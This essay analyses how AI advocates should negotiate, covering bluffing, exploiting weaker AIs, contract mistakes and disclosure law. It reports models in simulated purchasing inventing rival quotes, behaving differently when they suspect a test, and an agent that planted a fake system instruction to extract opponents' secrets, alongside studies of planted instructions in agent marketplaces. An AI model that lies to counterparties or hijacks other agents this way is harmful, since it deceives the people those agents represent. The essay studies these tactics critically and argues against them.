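In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45, when the real price was $2.55. A lawyer who did any of this would probably violate Rule 4.1.

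Lying doesn't seem necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it averaged $15,515, more than the three models that did lie: GPT-6 Sol ($14,428), Grok 4.7 ($10,537) and Opus 5.5 ($9,235). But these models differ in many ways besides honesty. A fairer comparison would run the same model with and without permission to lie.

Models' honesty has also gone up and down between versions. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 used deceptive negotiation tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely given up. For example, Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor was "quoting lower". But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that Opus 4.8 declined unethical actions because it feared consequences in the simulation. An advocate that is honest for that reason might lie when it expects nobody to check.

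The simulation probably distorts these results. The prompt tells models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, an instruction a hospital would be unwise to copy. Models also often recognise that they are being tested. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were only simulated. Its successor, Fable 5.2, remembered the paper describing the benchmark and suspected that its trading partners were fake, and it bargained weakly, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The tests show that models sometimes invent quotes, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in real purchasing.

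Users may also want their agents to lie. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) asked people which tactics they would accept, including lying, withholding information and emotional manipulation. Some answered for themselves and others set rules for an agent that would represent them. Inexperienced negotiators were more willing to accept deception from an agent than to practise it themselves, although earlier work had suggested that people become fairer when they program an agent. Experienced negotiators were comfortable with questionable tactics either way.

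In the last experiment, participants programmed an agent to negotiate for real money. Before sending it out, they negotiated once with someone else's agent and could then revise their instructions. Those who had faced a tough opponent became much more willing to have their own agent lie and manipulate emotions. If the same holds for companies, a hospital that has just lost to a vendor's better AI is especially likely to tell its next advocate to lie. The agents in this study were much simpler than current ones, but the finding is about the people who instruct them.

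### Three rules for an AI advocate

A developer could let its models bluff as much as lawyers are allowed to. The hospital's AI would then serve it as a human lawyer would, and experienced counterparties would know what to expect. But the legal convention rests on the assumption that listeners discount claims about limits, which the models' credulity scores make doubtful. The advocate would also have to distinguish positions from facts in every sentence it writes. A model that has learned to say falsely that "we cannot pay more than 80" could easily go on to invent a board decision setting that limit.

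Another possibility is to let an advocate bluff only against an equal. This fits Carson's and Strudler's arguments best, because an equal is more likely to expect bluffs and to be bluffing too. But it is hard to tell who is an equal. Models judge their own strength poorly, and the vendor may refuse to say which AI it uses. An advocate that earns more by bluffing also has an incentive to overrate its opponent. Even a model that bargains equally well can be trusting enough to believe a bluff.

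If an advocate may withhold information freely but never state a falsehood, no one has to make that judgement. The rule applies equally to every opponent, and a reviewer can check each claim against the facts the advocate had. It also fits the honesty rules that developers such as Anthropic already set for their models. The hospital can still open at 70, keep its limit secret and refuse to give its reasons.

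The rule should also cover half-truths. The advocate shouldn't use true statements to make the vendor believe something false about a checkable fact. For example, it shouldn't say "another supplier's prices start at 70" if the version at that price is useless to the hospital. It can still make a low offer, because an offer doesn't imply that the buyer can pay no more.

Some bluffs are borderline, such as waiting a week to reply in order to seem less eager. The advocate says nothing false, and no buyer owes a vendor a quick reply. But if the delay's only purpose is to create a false impression, it may conflict with a developer's ban on active deception. The hospital can usually get the same benefit by setting a real date for its decision and comparing other products until then.

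With that addition, the ban on falsehoods is the best of the three. The hospital may give up some profitable bluffs, but bluffing as lawyers do would hurt a trusting counterparty more than it would an experienced one. The ban also keeps the advocate's true statements credible. If the hospital later has a real quote at 70, that quote can lower the price only if the vendor believes it exists.

### Lying to even the odds

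The weaker side has the most sympathetic case for an exception to the rule against lying. If the vendor's AI would push the price to 90 through skill alone, the hospital's AI might bring it back to 80, where two equal AIs would have settled, by citing a false quote. The hospital would then only be recovering what it lost by having the weaker AI.

Self-interest alone may not stop the hospital from lying. Haggling honestly gives it a gain of 10, while a successful lie gives it 20. Suppose the vendor detects the lie with probability *d* and then ends the talks, leaving the hospital with no gain. Lying has the higher expected gain if

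20(1 − *d*) > 10,

which holds whenever *d* is below 50%. If a detected lie also costs the hospital 30 in legal fees and lost trust, the threshold falls to 20%. A stronger AI is probably more likely to ask for the written quote or notice a contradiction, so the lie is riskiest where the excuse for it is best. But a small enough chance of detection would still make it profitable.

The moral case for the exception is weak. Carson's argument is about responding to deception, and bargaining well isn't deception. A vendor that holds out for 90 leaves the hospital free to refuse, whereas a false quote leads the vendor to make a decision based on something that never happened.

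If the vendor is lying, the hospital has a stronger case for lying in return. Under Carson's principle, it could answer a false "we cannot go below 90" with a false "we cannot go above 80". But the advocate can protect the hospital without lying, by disregarding the claim, asking for proof of anything checkable and getting other quotes. Allowing lies in self-defence would also require the advocate to judge correctly that the other side lied first, and two suspicious AIs could each conclude that the other did.

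So the weaker side shouldn't lie either. It has honest alternatives, such as a single final offer or sealed bids.

### A policy of never answering

An honest advocate is in its most awkward position when the vendor asks, "Can you pay more than 85?" If the buyer can, the advocate would lose the buyer money by saying so and would have to lie to say no. It can safely decline to answer only if it would also decline when the true answer was no, because otherwise its refusal would reveal that the buyer can pay more.

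Suppose the vendor knows that the hospital's limit is equally likely to be 85 or 100, and will make one final offer. Before making it, the vendor asks whether the hospital can pay more than 85. If the hospital's advocate says "no" when the limit is 85 and declines to answer when it is 100, declining reveals the higher limit. The vendor then asks for 100, and the hospital gains nothing.

If the advocate always declines to reveal the hospital's limit, the vendor has to set its price without knowing it. Asking 85 gives the vendor a certain gain of 25, while asking 100 gives it 40 half the time, an average of 20. It therefore asks 85, and a hospital with a limit of 100 gains 15, the same as if its advocate had lied and been believed.

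A policy of never discussing limits works only if someone sets it before the advocate knows the limit, and the advocate follows it even when revealing the limit would help. A hospital with a limit of 85 will be tempted to reveal it. Each hospital that does so makes silence more suspicious for the others, so a developer is in a better position to set the policy than a single user. The advocate can then truthfully reply, "I never discuss our limits, whatever they are."

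The policy also has to cover indirect questions. If the vendor asks whether the hospital would sign at 95, the advocate can invite it to make a formal offer and say that the hospital will reply. It should treat questions about deadlines and budgets the same way, since the answers can reveal the hospital's limit. The policy doesn't have to cover genuine rival quotes, but the advocate shouldn't mention them every time they are good, or the vendor will learn that silence means the hospital has no good ones.

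The advocate can still make firm statements if the hospital makes them true. In the earlier example, the hospital's software blocks any agreement above 85 until a person approves it. The advocate can truthfully say, "I can't agree to more than 85 without approval," which may slow the vendor down. But "the hospital cannot pay more than 85" would still be false.

Staying silent sometimes gains a negotiator less than a successful lie would. If the hospital's limit is instead either 70 or 100, asking 70 gives the vendor only 10, while asking 100 gives it an average of 20, so it asks 100. A hospital with a limit of 100 then gains nothing, whereas a lie that the vendor believed would have lowered the price to 70 and gained the hospital 30. A hospital with a limit of 70 walks away from a deal that would have been worth 10 to the two sides together.

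An experienced vendor wouldn't believe an unsupported claim that the limit is 70, since every hospital would make it. The hospital therefore loses little by being honest with such a vendor, but it could lose as much as 30 by being honest with a trusting AI. The principal should know this before choosing an advocate that won't lie.

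## Taking advantage of the other side's weaker AI

An advocate that never lies can still take most of the surplus from a weaker opponent. Suppose the hospital now has the better AI, and two equal AIs would settle at 80. The hospital's advocate could push the price towards 60 in several ways, which differ in how much the result reflects the vendor's own judgment.

| Conduct | Example | What the vendor still decides |
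| --- | --- | --- |
| Better preparation and argument | The advocate shows that similar hospitals pay about 70. | Everything, since its AI can check the figures and refuse |
| Exploiting a predictable habit | The advocate opens very low because the vendor's AI always meets it halfway. | Whether to sell, though a quirk sets the price |
| Probing for secrets | The advocate rewords a question until the vendor's AI reveals its limit. | Whether to sell, but no longer what to keep private |
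| Using a known mistake | The advocate accepts a quote that leaves out the support fee. | Whether to accept a deal that it misunderstands |
| Tampering | The advocate hides an instruction in a document. | Nothing, if the instruction works |

### Better preparation and argument

Better preparation is the easiest advantage to justify. If the hospital's advocate has studied what other hospitals pay and the vendor's AI hasn't, the vendor gets a lower price, as it would with a good human buyer. Banning the use of this advantage would also discourage the work that finds better deals for both sides.

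Preparation also seems to help. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues had people write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other, in more than 180,000 negotiations over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. It reached agreement 81% of the time, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it took and the 97th for how its opponents rated the experience.

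The researchers had an AI rate each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better because they closed more deals. In completed deals, dominant agents took a larger share than warm ones but created less value in total. "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to be ruthless, struggled because its opponents kept walking away. But a warm agent can still leave the other side very little. "Therapist 2.0" did well with instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value".

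In that first version, all the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition shows the effect of better instructions, not of pitting a strong model against a weak one. Ruthlessness might work better against an opponent that fails to walk away when it should.

The best argument against unlimited persuasion is that some of it works by exploiting the software, not by showing the merits of the deal. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research in which manipulative page designs steered AI agents more readily than they steered people. Venkit and colleagues found that models, even larger and more capable ones, became more cautious when a misleading image was described to them in words but were easier to sway when they saw the image itself. The advocate can check an argument by asking whether it would also persuade a competent person at the vendor who had time to examine it. A comparison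 of prices would pass, but a picture that sways only the AI would not.

### Predictable habits

Suppose the vendor's AI opens at 100 and always settles halfway between the two opening offers. If the hospital opens at *b*, the price is

(100 + *b*) ÷ 2.

If the hospital opens at 60, it pays 80, and if it opens at 40, it pays 70. If it opens at 20, it pays 60 and takes the whole surplus. The advocate has said nothing false, and nothing about the software or the market has changed.

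Real models have weaker versions of this habit. In simulations by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, when both sides knew each other's limits, all five general models split the surplus almost evenly, giving the buyer 50% to 56%. The rules encouraged even splits by setting the price midway between the two final offers. In the car negotiations by Cosentino and colleagues, the final agreement depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued.

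*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "policy exploitation" when an agent finds a flaw in the other agent and builds a strategy around it. A stronger agent is better able to do this because it is more likely to spot the flaw.

Strong models have such flaws too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents ordered meals and hired contractors for customers. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate in the other tests, but in some conditions it always took the first proposal.

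Taking the first offer can hurt the buyer, who may miss a better one, and any business that takes longer to make a better one. The size of the loss is uncertain. In a related test of whether agents favoured businesses listed first, all three businesses were identical, and if their proposals were equally good too, the buyer lost nothing by taking the first. But an agent that doesn't wait for the other proposals can't check whether they are equally good. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

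An advocate should arguably be allowed to exploit the other AI's habits because human negotiators have always exploited habits. Buyers, for example, wait for the end of the quarter because they know salespeople have targets to meet. A vendor can also change its AI's bargaining policy, and losing money gives it a reason to. On the other hand, the vendor may never have chosen the policy or even know about it. In a single negotiation, the case for allowing exploitation seems stronger, because the hospital's low offer is visible and the vendor's limit of 60 still protects it from a loss.

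### Secrets the other AI gives away

Weak AIs often reveal their principals' limits, so the hospital's advocate could ask, "What is the lowest price you would accept?" If the vendor's AI answers 60, the hospital can offer 61, which leaves the vendor with almost no gain from the deal.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines exploiting an information advantage as an agent using private information to benefit itself at the expense of others or the group. That definition is too broad for bargaining over price, where every reduction benefits the buyer at the seller's expense. Under it, an advocate that researched the vendor's costs would be as much at fault as one that tricked the vendor's AI into disclosing them. A norm has to depend on how the advocate got the information.

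The advocate may ask the vendor's AI for the vendor's limit and use the answer, because a plain question leaves the vendor free to refuse. But if the AI refuses and the advocate then tries forty wordings until one works, the advocate knows that the vendor wanted to keep its limit private and is looking for a wording that gets the AI to reveal it. A person might also give in to persistent questions, but would at least notice the pressure and could end the conversation.

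The informed agents in simulations by Miceli-Barone and colleagues got the worse deals, so the secret may be worth less than it seems. But this is a poor reason to permit probing, because a better advocate would probably make better use of the number.

Under Rule 4.4(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer who receives a document or electronic information relating to the client's case, and knows or reasonably should know that it was sent inadvertently, must promptly notify the sender. The rule doesn't require the lawyer to return the material or disregard what it says, and leaves those questions to other law.

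If the vendor's AI accidentally attaches the vendor's internal pricing spreadsheet to a quote, the hospital's advocate should tell the vendor straight away, by analogy with Rule 4.4(b). It should also stop reading, because the file may contain the prices of other hospitals that have no part in the negotiation. The rule fits less well when the vendor's AI states the vendor's limit in reply to a question, because the AI sent that message deliberately, even though the vendor would have objected.

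### Known mistakes

Suppose the vendor means to charge 80, but its AI leaves out the support fee of 8 and quotes "72, including support". The hospital's advocate notices the mistake and could accept at once, and the vendor would then have agreed to a price it never meant to offer.

The California Court of Appeal's *Stare v. Tate* (1971) dealt with a similar error. Joan and Tim Tate were dividing their property in a divorce, and disagreed about the value of a building that they owned jointly with Tim's brother. Joan's lawyer valued it at $550,000 and calculated the couple's half as follows:

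| | Lawyer's figure | Correct figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the building | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Value after subtracting debts of about $308,363 | $141,637 | $241,637 |
| The couple's half | $70,082 | $120,819 |

Tim's accountant spotted the error. Tim's lawyer reasoned that the mistaken figure roughly matched Tim's own, lower valuation and put $70,082 in the counteroffer. For the other properties with debts, the lawyer listed the value and the debts, but for this one he gave only the final figure, which made the mistake harder to find. The parties signed. After the divorce, Tim sent Joan a copy of her lawyer's calculation with a note pointing out the "$100,000.00 MISTAKE IN YOUR FIGURES". She sued a month later.

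Joan won on appeal. California law let a court rewrite a contract when one party had made a mistake that the other "knew or suspected", and the court ordered that the agreement be rewritten to match her valuation. It didn't matter that her lawyer had been careless or that Tim had never agreed to $550,000. The court accepted that such settlement talks are usually "a high stake game of poker", but this didn't give Tim a right to profit from the mistake.

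The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, generalises the point in two sections. Under section 153, a party can cancel a contract over its own mistake if all of these conditions hold:

1. The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which the party made the contract.
2. It had a material effect on the exchange, to that party's disadvantage.
3. The party did not bear the risk of the mistake, for example because the contract assigned it that risk.
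4. Enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

Under Section 161, silence about a known fact counts as asserting that the fact doesn't exist, but only in certain cases. One is when speaking up would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption and staying silent would fall short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. Another is when speaking up would correct a mistake about what a written agreement contains or does. The missing support fee could fall under both sections, and the hospital might have to give up its saving of 8.

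California courts have applied a similar test. Under a 2007 appeal decision excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, a party can cancel a contract if the other side knew of or caused the party's mistake. Otherwise, the party must meet conditions much like those of section 153, including that enforcement would be unconscionable.

English law is less generous to the mistaken party. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The judges held that a seller who merely let a buyer go on believing this could still enforce the sale. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), one company used the wrong unloading date when it calculated what the other owed for a ship's delay. The other company's employee noticed and kept quiet, and the court upheld the settlement. For a mistake to undo a contract, it generally has to concern a term, such as the price, and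 not just the reasons for agreeing to it.

The best argument for silence comes from the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, who argued in 1978 that the law should let people profit from information they have deliberately worked to acquire, since otherwise they would stop looking for it. A hospital that has spent months studying the market shouldn't have to share its research with the vendor. But noticing that a quote is missing a fee takes no such work, and the hospital could point out the mistake in one sentence.

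So the advocate should correct the error before accepting. It can simply ask, "Your quote of 72 includes support, but your price list charges 8 for it. Is that right?" If a person at the vendor confirms 72, the hospital can keep the saving, because the vendor then knows what it is offering.

### Whose knowledge counts when the AI notices

In Tim Tate's case, people noticed the mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what happens when computer programs make the contract and no person is watching.

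Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the standing buy and sell offers there. In April 2017 it changed some passwords without updating the program, which lost access to outside market prices, and the exchange ran short of offers. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay loans, and it bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

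The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Four of the five judges reasoned that because its program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the relevant knowledge was its programmer's. They asked whether, between writing the software and the trades, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm from unexpected events. They also held that the customers'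 mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts.

Jonathan Mance disagreed, calling computers "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded. He thought the answer was obvious, because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown.

The majority's test works badly for an AI advocate. The model's developer trained it without knowing of the hospital or the vendor, and perhaps nobody at the hospital read the quote. The AI might still have noted in its log that the support fee was missing. If only human knowledge counted, the hospital could profit from every mistake its AI noticed, as long as its staff never looked. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for an AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic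 Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this question for systems that run without a human in the loop.

Existing case law already covers part of this problem. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, a hospital that told its advocate never to correct the vendor's errors could be responsible for the result, because it would have planned to exploit them. The court also treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

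For the remaining cases, courts could treat what the AI noticed as known to its principal. Tim Tate testified that he learned of the error only after signing, but his side never disputed that his lawyer's knowledge bound him. A hospital that sends an AI in place of a lawyer shouldn't be in a better position. What the AI noticed may be hard to prove, since a log may be missing or may not show why the AI accepted an offer. Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable person would have seen in the quote. It would also cover an AI that should have noticed the error but didn't.

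### Tampering

An entry in Vaccaro's competition, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction. The message asked for their private bargaining positions and falsely promised to keep the answers hidden. The agent then pressed for terms close to what they had revealed. It took more value than any other agent in the first version of *Advancing AI Negotiations*, but its opponents rated it in the bottom 4%, which hurt its overall ranking. Its creator reported working for a company that provides AI negotiation tools to major corporations, so the tactic will probably be used outside research.

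Whether tampering works can depend on how capable the other side's AI is. Bansal and colleagues compared planted instructions with ordinary manipulation in a simulated market. Some businesses added fake awards, invented customer numbers or frightening claims about rivals to their descriptions, while others added text posing as a command to the customer's AI. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the harsher kind of planted instruction brought the manipulating restaurant an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments from Gemini. GPT-4o and two small models were much weaker, and planted instructions often redirected all of their payments.

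A vendor can invite security tests of its AI, but a competitor who tampers with that AI in a live negotiation has no such invitation. This weakens the best argument for allowing tampering, which treats it as a security problem because the message is only text, the vendor chose an AI that obeys it, and attacks push everyone to buy better protection. Vaccaro's study, as 凤凰网 reports it, describes such tactics as weakening the other agent's ability to represent its user's interests. When that happens, nobody is negotiating for the vendor, so it hasn't simply made a bad bargain.

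Others are harmed too. The planted text in Microsoft's tests included false accusations against rival restaurants, which would have lost customers as a result. Influence can also spread from one AI to another. In Venkit and colleagues' simulated social networks, a single persuasive agent could shift a whole network because the agents it persuaded repeated its argument. Their study was about persuasion rather than planted instructions, but a vendor whose AIs share notes could face a similar problem.

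Widespread tampering would also force honest agents to treat every message as a possible attack, and Liu's tests suggest that such suspicion makes many deals fail. An advocate should therefore never tamper, even if its principal tells it to. It may still write for a machine reader. For example, a visible note saying that the hospital needs data in a certain format gives the vendor's AI information it can weigh for its principal.

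### Would the counterparty still call it bargaining?

No list can cover every tactic, so an advocate needs a working rule for new ones. It may use a tactic if the people at the vendor would still call it bargaining after seeing every message, including any hidden text, and learning what the advocate knew when it sent each one.

If the vendor learned that the hospital would have paid 100, it might regret selling at 70, but it would recognise that the hospital had only kept its limit private. One way to separate regret from a real grievance is to ask whether the vendor would reasonably demand its money back or would only tell its AI to bargain harder next time. In the second case, the conduct was bargaining. Joan Tate went to court after she saw the whole exchange, which her former husband couldn't resist showing her.

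Early in the talks, a vendor's AI might include a reporting module, worth 6, in the hospital's package at no extra charge. Later it loses track and offers the hospital a choice between the same module and 6 off the price. If the hospital's advocate silently takes the 6, it is knowingly using a mistake, and the vendor would want the money back. The advocate can instead write, "That module is already in our package, so we'd prefer 6 off the price." The vendor may then agree or withdraw the offer, and either way it knows what it is giving. Mentioning the earlier concession also protects the hospital if the vendor's AI is the stronger one and is trying to present an old concession as a new one.

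Exploiting a habit a thousand times is harder to judge. Suppose a purchasing group buys for a thousand hospitals from the vendor whose AI always meets it halfway. By opening at 40,000 dollars instead of 60,000, the group saves 10,000 dollars on each contract, or 10 million in total. The vendor would call any one of these negotiations tough bargaining, but it might feel differently about the whole series, especially if the group had set out to map the AI's weaknesses. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) describes an agent built to do this in economic games against AIs and people. The agent estimates how the other players respond, varies its moves at random and adopts only changes that pass a check for real gains.

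Scale alone doesn't stop this from being bargaining here, because the vendor has the same thousand records and can fix its AI after the first ten. The verdict would change if the purchasing group made offers it didn't intend to honour, just to see how the vendor's AI reacted. It would also change if the AI began selling at 55, below the vendor's cost of 60, which the group would have to recognise as a malfunction.

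The case is different when the vendor has the stronger AI, and it exploits the same habit in the AIs of a thousand hospitals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the split of the surplus varied markedly with the company that made the model, so hospitals using the same model may well share a weakness. Each hospital sees only its own contract, which looks ordinary, so none of them can spot the pattern. For the test to work here, a hospital has to imagine seeing the other 999 contracts too. A vendor that charged hospitals more because of a known flaw in their AI would struggle to persuade them that this was bargaining.

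The rule has weaknesses. If every company probed its rivals' AIs for secrets, people might come to regard that as normal. An advocate that benefits from a tactic is also a poor judge of how the other side would see it. When in doubt, it can tell the vendor the relevant fact before closing the deal, so it doesn't have to guess the vendor's reaction.

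## Telling the other side about an AI and its strength

When the hospital's advocate points out the missing support fee, it corrects a fact about the deal. It could also tell the vendor about itself. The table separates four things it might disclose, because they differ in who can use them and how much disclosing them would hurt the hospital.

| What the advocate discloses | Who at the vendor can use it | How |
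| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI is acting for the hospital | Staff who read its messages | They can ask who has authority to sign, and stop reading friendliness as a sign of goodwill |
| Which system it is | Technical staff | They can run practice negotiations against the same model |
| It is probably stronger than the vendor's AI | Managers | They can bring in a person or a better model before closing |
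| Facts it has found | Anyone deciding on the deal, including the vendor's AI | They can change the price or the terms |

The first disclosure barely weakens the hospital's position. The second also helps a vendor that wants to search the model for weaknesses. The third is a judgment, and models judge their own strength poorly, so an advocate could sincerely claim an advantage it doesn't have. The fourth can cost the hospital the most money, since the facts it reveals may be why the hospital is getting a good price.

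### No general duty to volunteer facts

The classic American case is the Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). In February 1815, Hector Organ was bargaining in New Orleans for 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. Early one Sunday he heard that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty, and he called on Francis Girault, a partner in the firm selling the tobacco. Girault asked whether there was any news that would raise its price. Organ stayed silent, and they agreed on $7,544.69. A handbill made the news public at eight that morning, and the tobacco's price rose by 30 to 50 percent. The firm took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

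Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. He wrote that a contrary rule would be hard to limit where both sides had equal access to the information. But neither side may "say or do anything tending to impose upon the other". The trial judge had told the jury to find for Organ instead of letting it decide whether Organ had imposed on Girault, so the Supreme Court ordered a new trial on that question.

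This rule also protects the hospital's market research. A court would probably reject an objection that the vendor lacked equal access to information only a powerful AI could assemble from thousands of public contracts, because the vendor could have read the same contracts or bought a better AI. The strength of the hospital's AI is even less like the information that buyers and sellers usually have to disclose, because it concerns neither the software nor the market for it.

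The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* includes exceptions besides those for known mistakes. Someone who has said something true but misleading may have to add what they left out, and someone whose earlier statement has become false may have to correct it. If the advocate says in March that it runs on a small free model, and the hospital upgrades it in April, it should tell the vendor. A person must also speak up when a relation of trust entitles the other side to know. A vendor's AI could create such a relation by offering to advise the hospital on which package it needs, and would then find it hard to claim that it was only bargaining.

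### A fact that could save a life

The hardest case for the general rule is the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962). David Spaulding, aged 20, was a passenger in John Zimmerman's car when it collided with another in 1956. Spaulding's own doctors found broken bones and concussion. A neurologist who examined him for the defence also found an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery from the heart, and warned Zimmerman's lawyers that it might rupture and kill him. The lawyers did not tell Spaulding, and he settled for $6,500. Two years later his family doctor found the aneurysm during an army reserve check-up, and a surgeon operated.

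The court let Spaulding reopen the settlement, but on narrow grounds. He was legally a minor, so a judge had to approve the settlement, and the defence had let the judge do so without telling him about the aneurysm. According to the trial judge, no rule required the defence to tell Spaulding during the negotiations. The judge would otherwise have been inclined to leave Spaulding to pursue claims against his own doctor and lawyer.

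A capability gap could produce this situation more often. When Spaulding's doctor looked again at the X-rays from just after the accident, he could see the aneurysm beginning. A stronger AI might spot such a sign in images that both sides have, while the other side misses it. Under Marshall's reasoning, the stronger side could then stay silent, because both sides had the same X-rays. But his reasoning is about letting traders profit from what they learn, and a lower settlement can't justify leaving someone in danger of death.

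### Laws on revealing an AI

Legislators have concentrated on the first disclosure. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that the EU postponed some other parts of the Act in July but kept this date. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own names, must make sure people dealing directly with an AI know that it is one, unless this is obvious. Those people include professionals as well as consumers, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

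The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an AI agent that negotiates or concludes contracts must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The guidelines aren't binding, and Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* argues that they go beyond the AI Act. Article 50 of the Act covers systems "intended" to interact directly with people, while the guidelines cover any agent capable of doing so.

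If the hospital's AI advocate emails a salesperson at the vendor, it has to say that it is an AI. This duty doesn't apply if the advocate exchanges data only with the vendor's AI and the output isn't meant to reach a person, or if a hospital employee gets private advice from an AI but writes the messages personally.

American state laws mostly protect consumers:

- Maine requires a clear notice whenever a chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, under the statute reproduced in FindLaw's *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD*.
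- Utah requires an answer when a consumer clearly asks, and a prominent notice without being asked in higher-risk dealings such as financial, health or legal services. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* compares the two states' rules.
- California already bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale. A law signed on 28 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), adds duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must try in good faith to connect a customer who asks with a person within 15 minutes or make an appointment. Channels reserved for dealings between businesses are exempt.
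- Colorado replaced its broader AI Act in May 2026. The new law, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

None of these rules requires anyone to disclose which model is acting or how capable it is. Under the EU guidelines, a purely technical description, such as saying that a system uses language models, is not enough on its own. One stated purpose of Article 50 is to help people calibrate their trust. Being told that the other party is an AI helps them do so only roughly, because the notice is the same for a cheap chatbot and a flagship model trained to bargain.

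### What silence could reveal

A duty to disclose an AI advocate's strength might be unnecessary. The argument for this adapts one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods.

Suppose the vendor's AI can push the price above 80 by 0, 5, 10 or 15, and the hospital considers each equally likely. Before it will negotiate, the hospital insists on a discount of 7.5, the advantage it expects to face. A vendor whose AI has no advantage then gets only 72.5. If the vendor can prove that its AI has no advantage, the hospital drops the discount and the vendor gets 80.

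Once every such vendor offers proof, the vendors who stay silent have an advantage of 5, 10 or 15, so the discount for them rises to 10. The vendor with an advantage of 5 now does better by proving it, and so on up the scale.

| Vendor's advantage | Discount if it stays silent | Price if it stays silent | Price if it proves its advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.5 | 72.5 | 80 |
| 5 | 10 | 75 | 80 |
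| 10 | 12.5 | 77.5 | 80 |
| 15 | 15 | 80 | 80 |

Each row assumes that the vendors above it have already disclosed. In the end only the vendor with the strongest AI stays silent, so the other side can infer the AI's strength from that silence.

Even a modest cost of proof stops this partway. If proof costs 4, the vendors with advantages of 0 and 5 still offer it, since each keeps 76, while silence would leave them with 72.5 and 75 respectively. The vendor with an advantage of 10 stays silent because it then gets 77.5. The strongest vendor also stays silent and gets 82.5, because the hospital can't tell the two apart.

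### Why the argument often fails

The first difficulty is proving how strong an AI is. If vendors could claim without proof that their AI was weak, all of them would, and the hospital would learn nothing. The European Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could hold electronic attestations of an agent's identity, attributes and authority. Such an attestation could perhaps include the model's name, but a specially trained small model can bargain better than a flagship model, and a vendor could switch models after the check.

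An AI's strength also depends on the task and the opponent, so a single score could mislead the hospital. A certificate based on practice negotiations over similar software contracts would be more useful, though someone would have to design the tests and keep them up to date.

The listener must also notice the silence and draw the right conclusion. Girault asked Organ a direct question, got no answer and sold the tobacco anyway. Organ's lawyer told the Supreme Court that Organ's silence could as easily have meant yes as no. The people with weaker models in Project Deal didn't notice their disadvantage even afterwards, and a weak AI may be no more suspicious than they were.

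Admitting weakness helps mainly before talks begin, when it reassures a hospital that is still choosing a vendor. Once the two sides are haggling, a vendor that proves its AI is weak invites the hospital to press harder. A vendor with a weak AI therefore has a reason to keep quiet, so the hospital can no longer take silence as a sign that the AI is strong.

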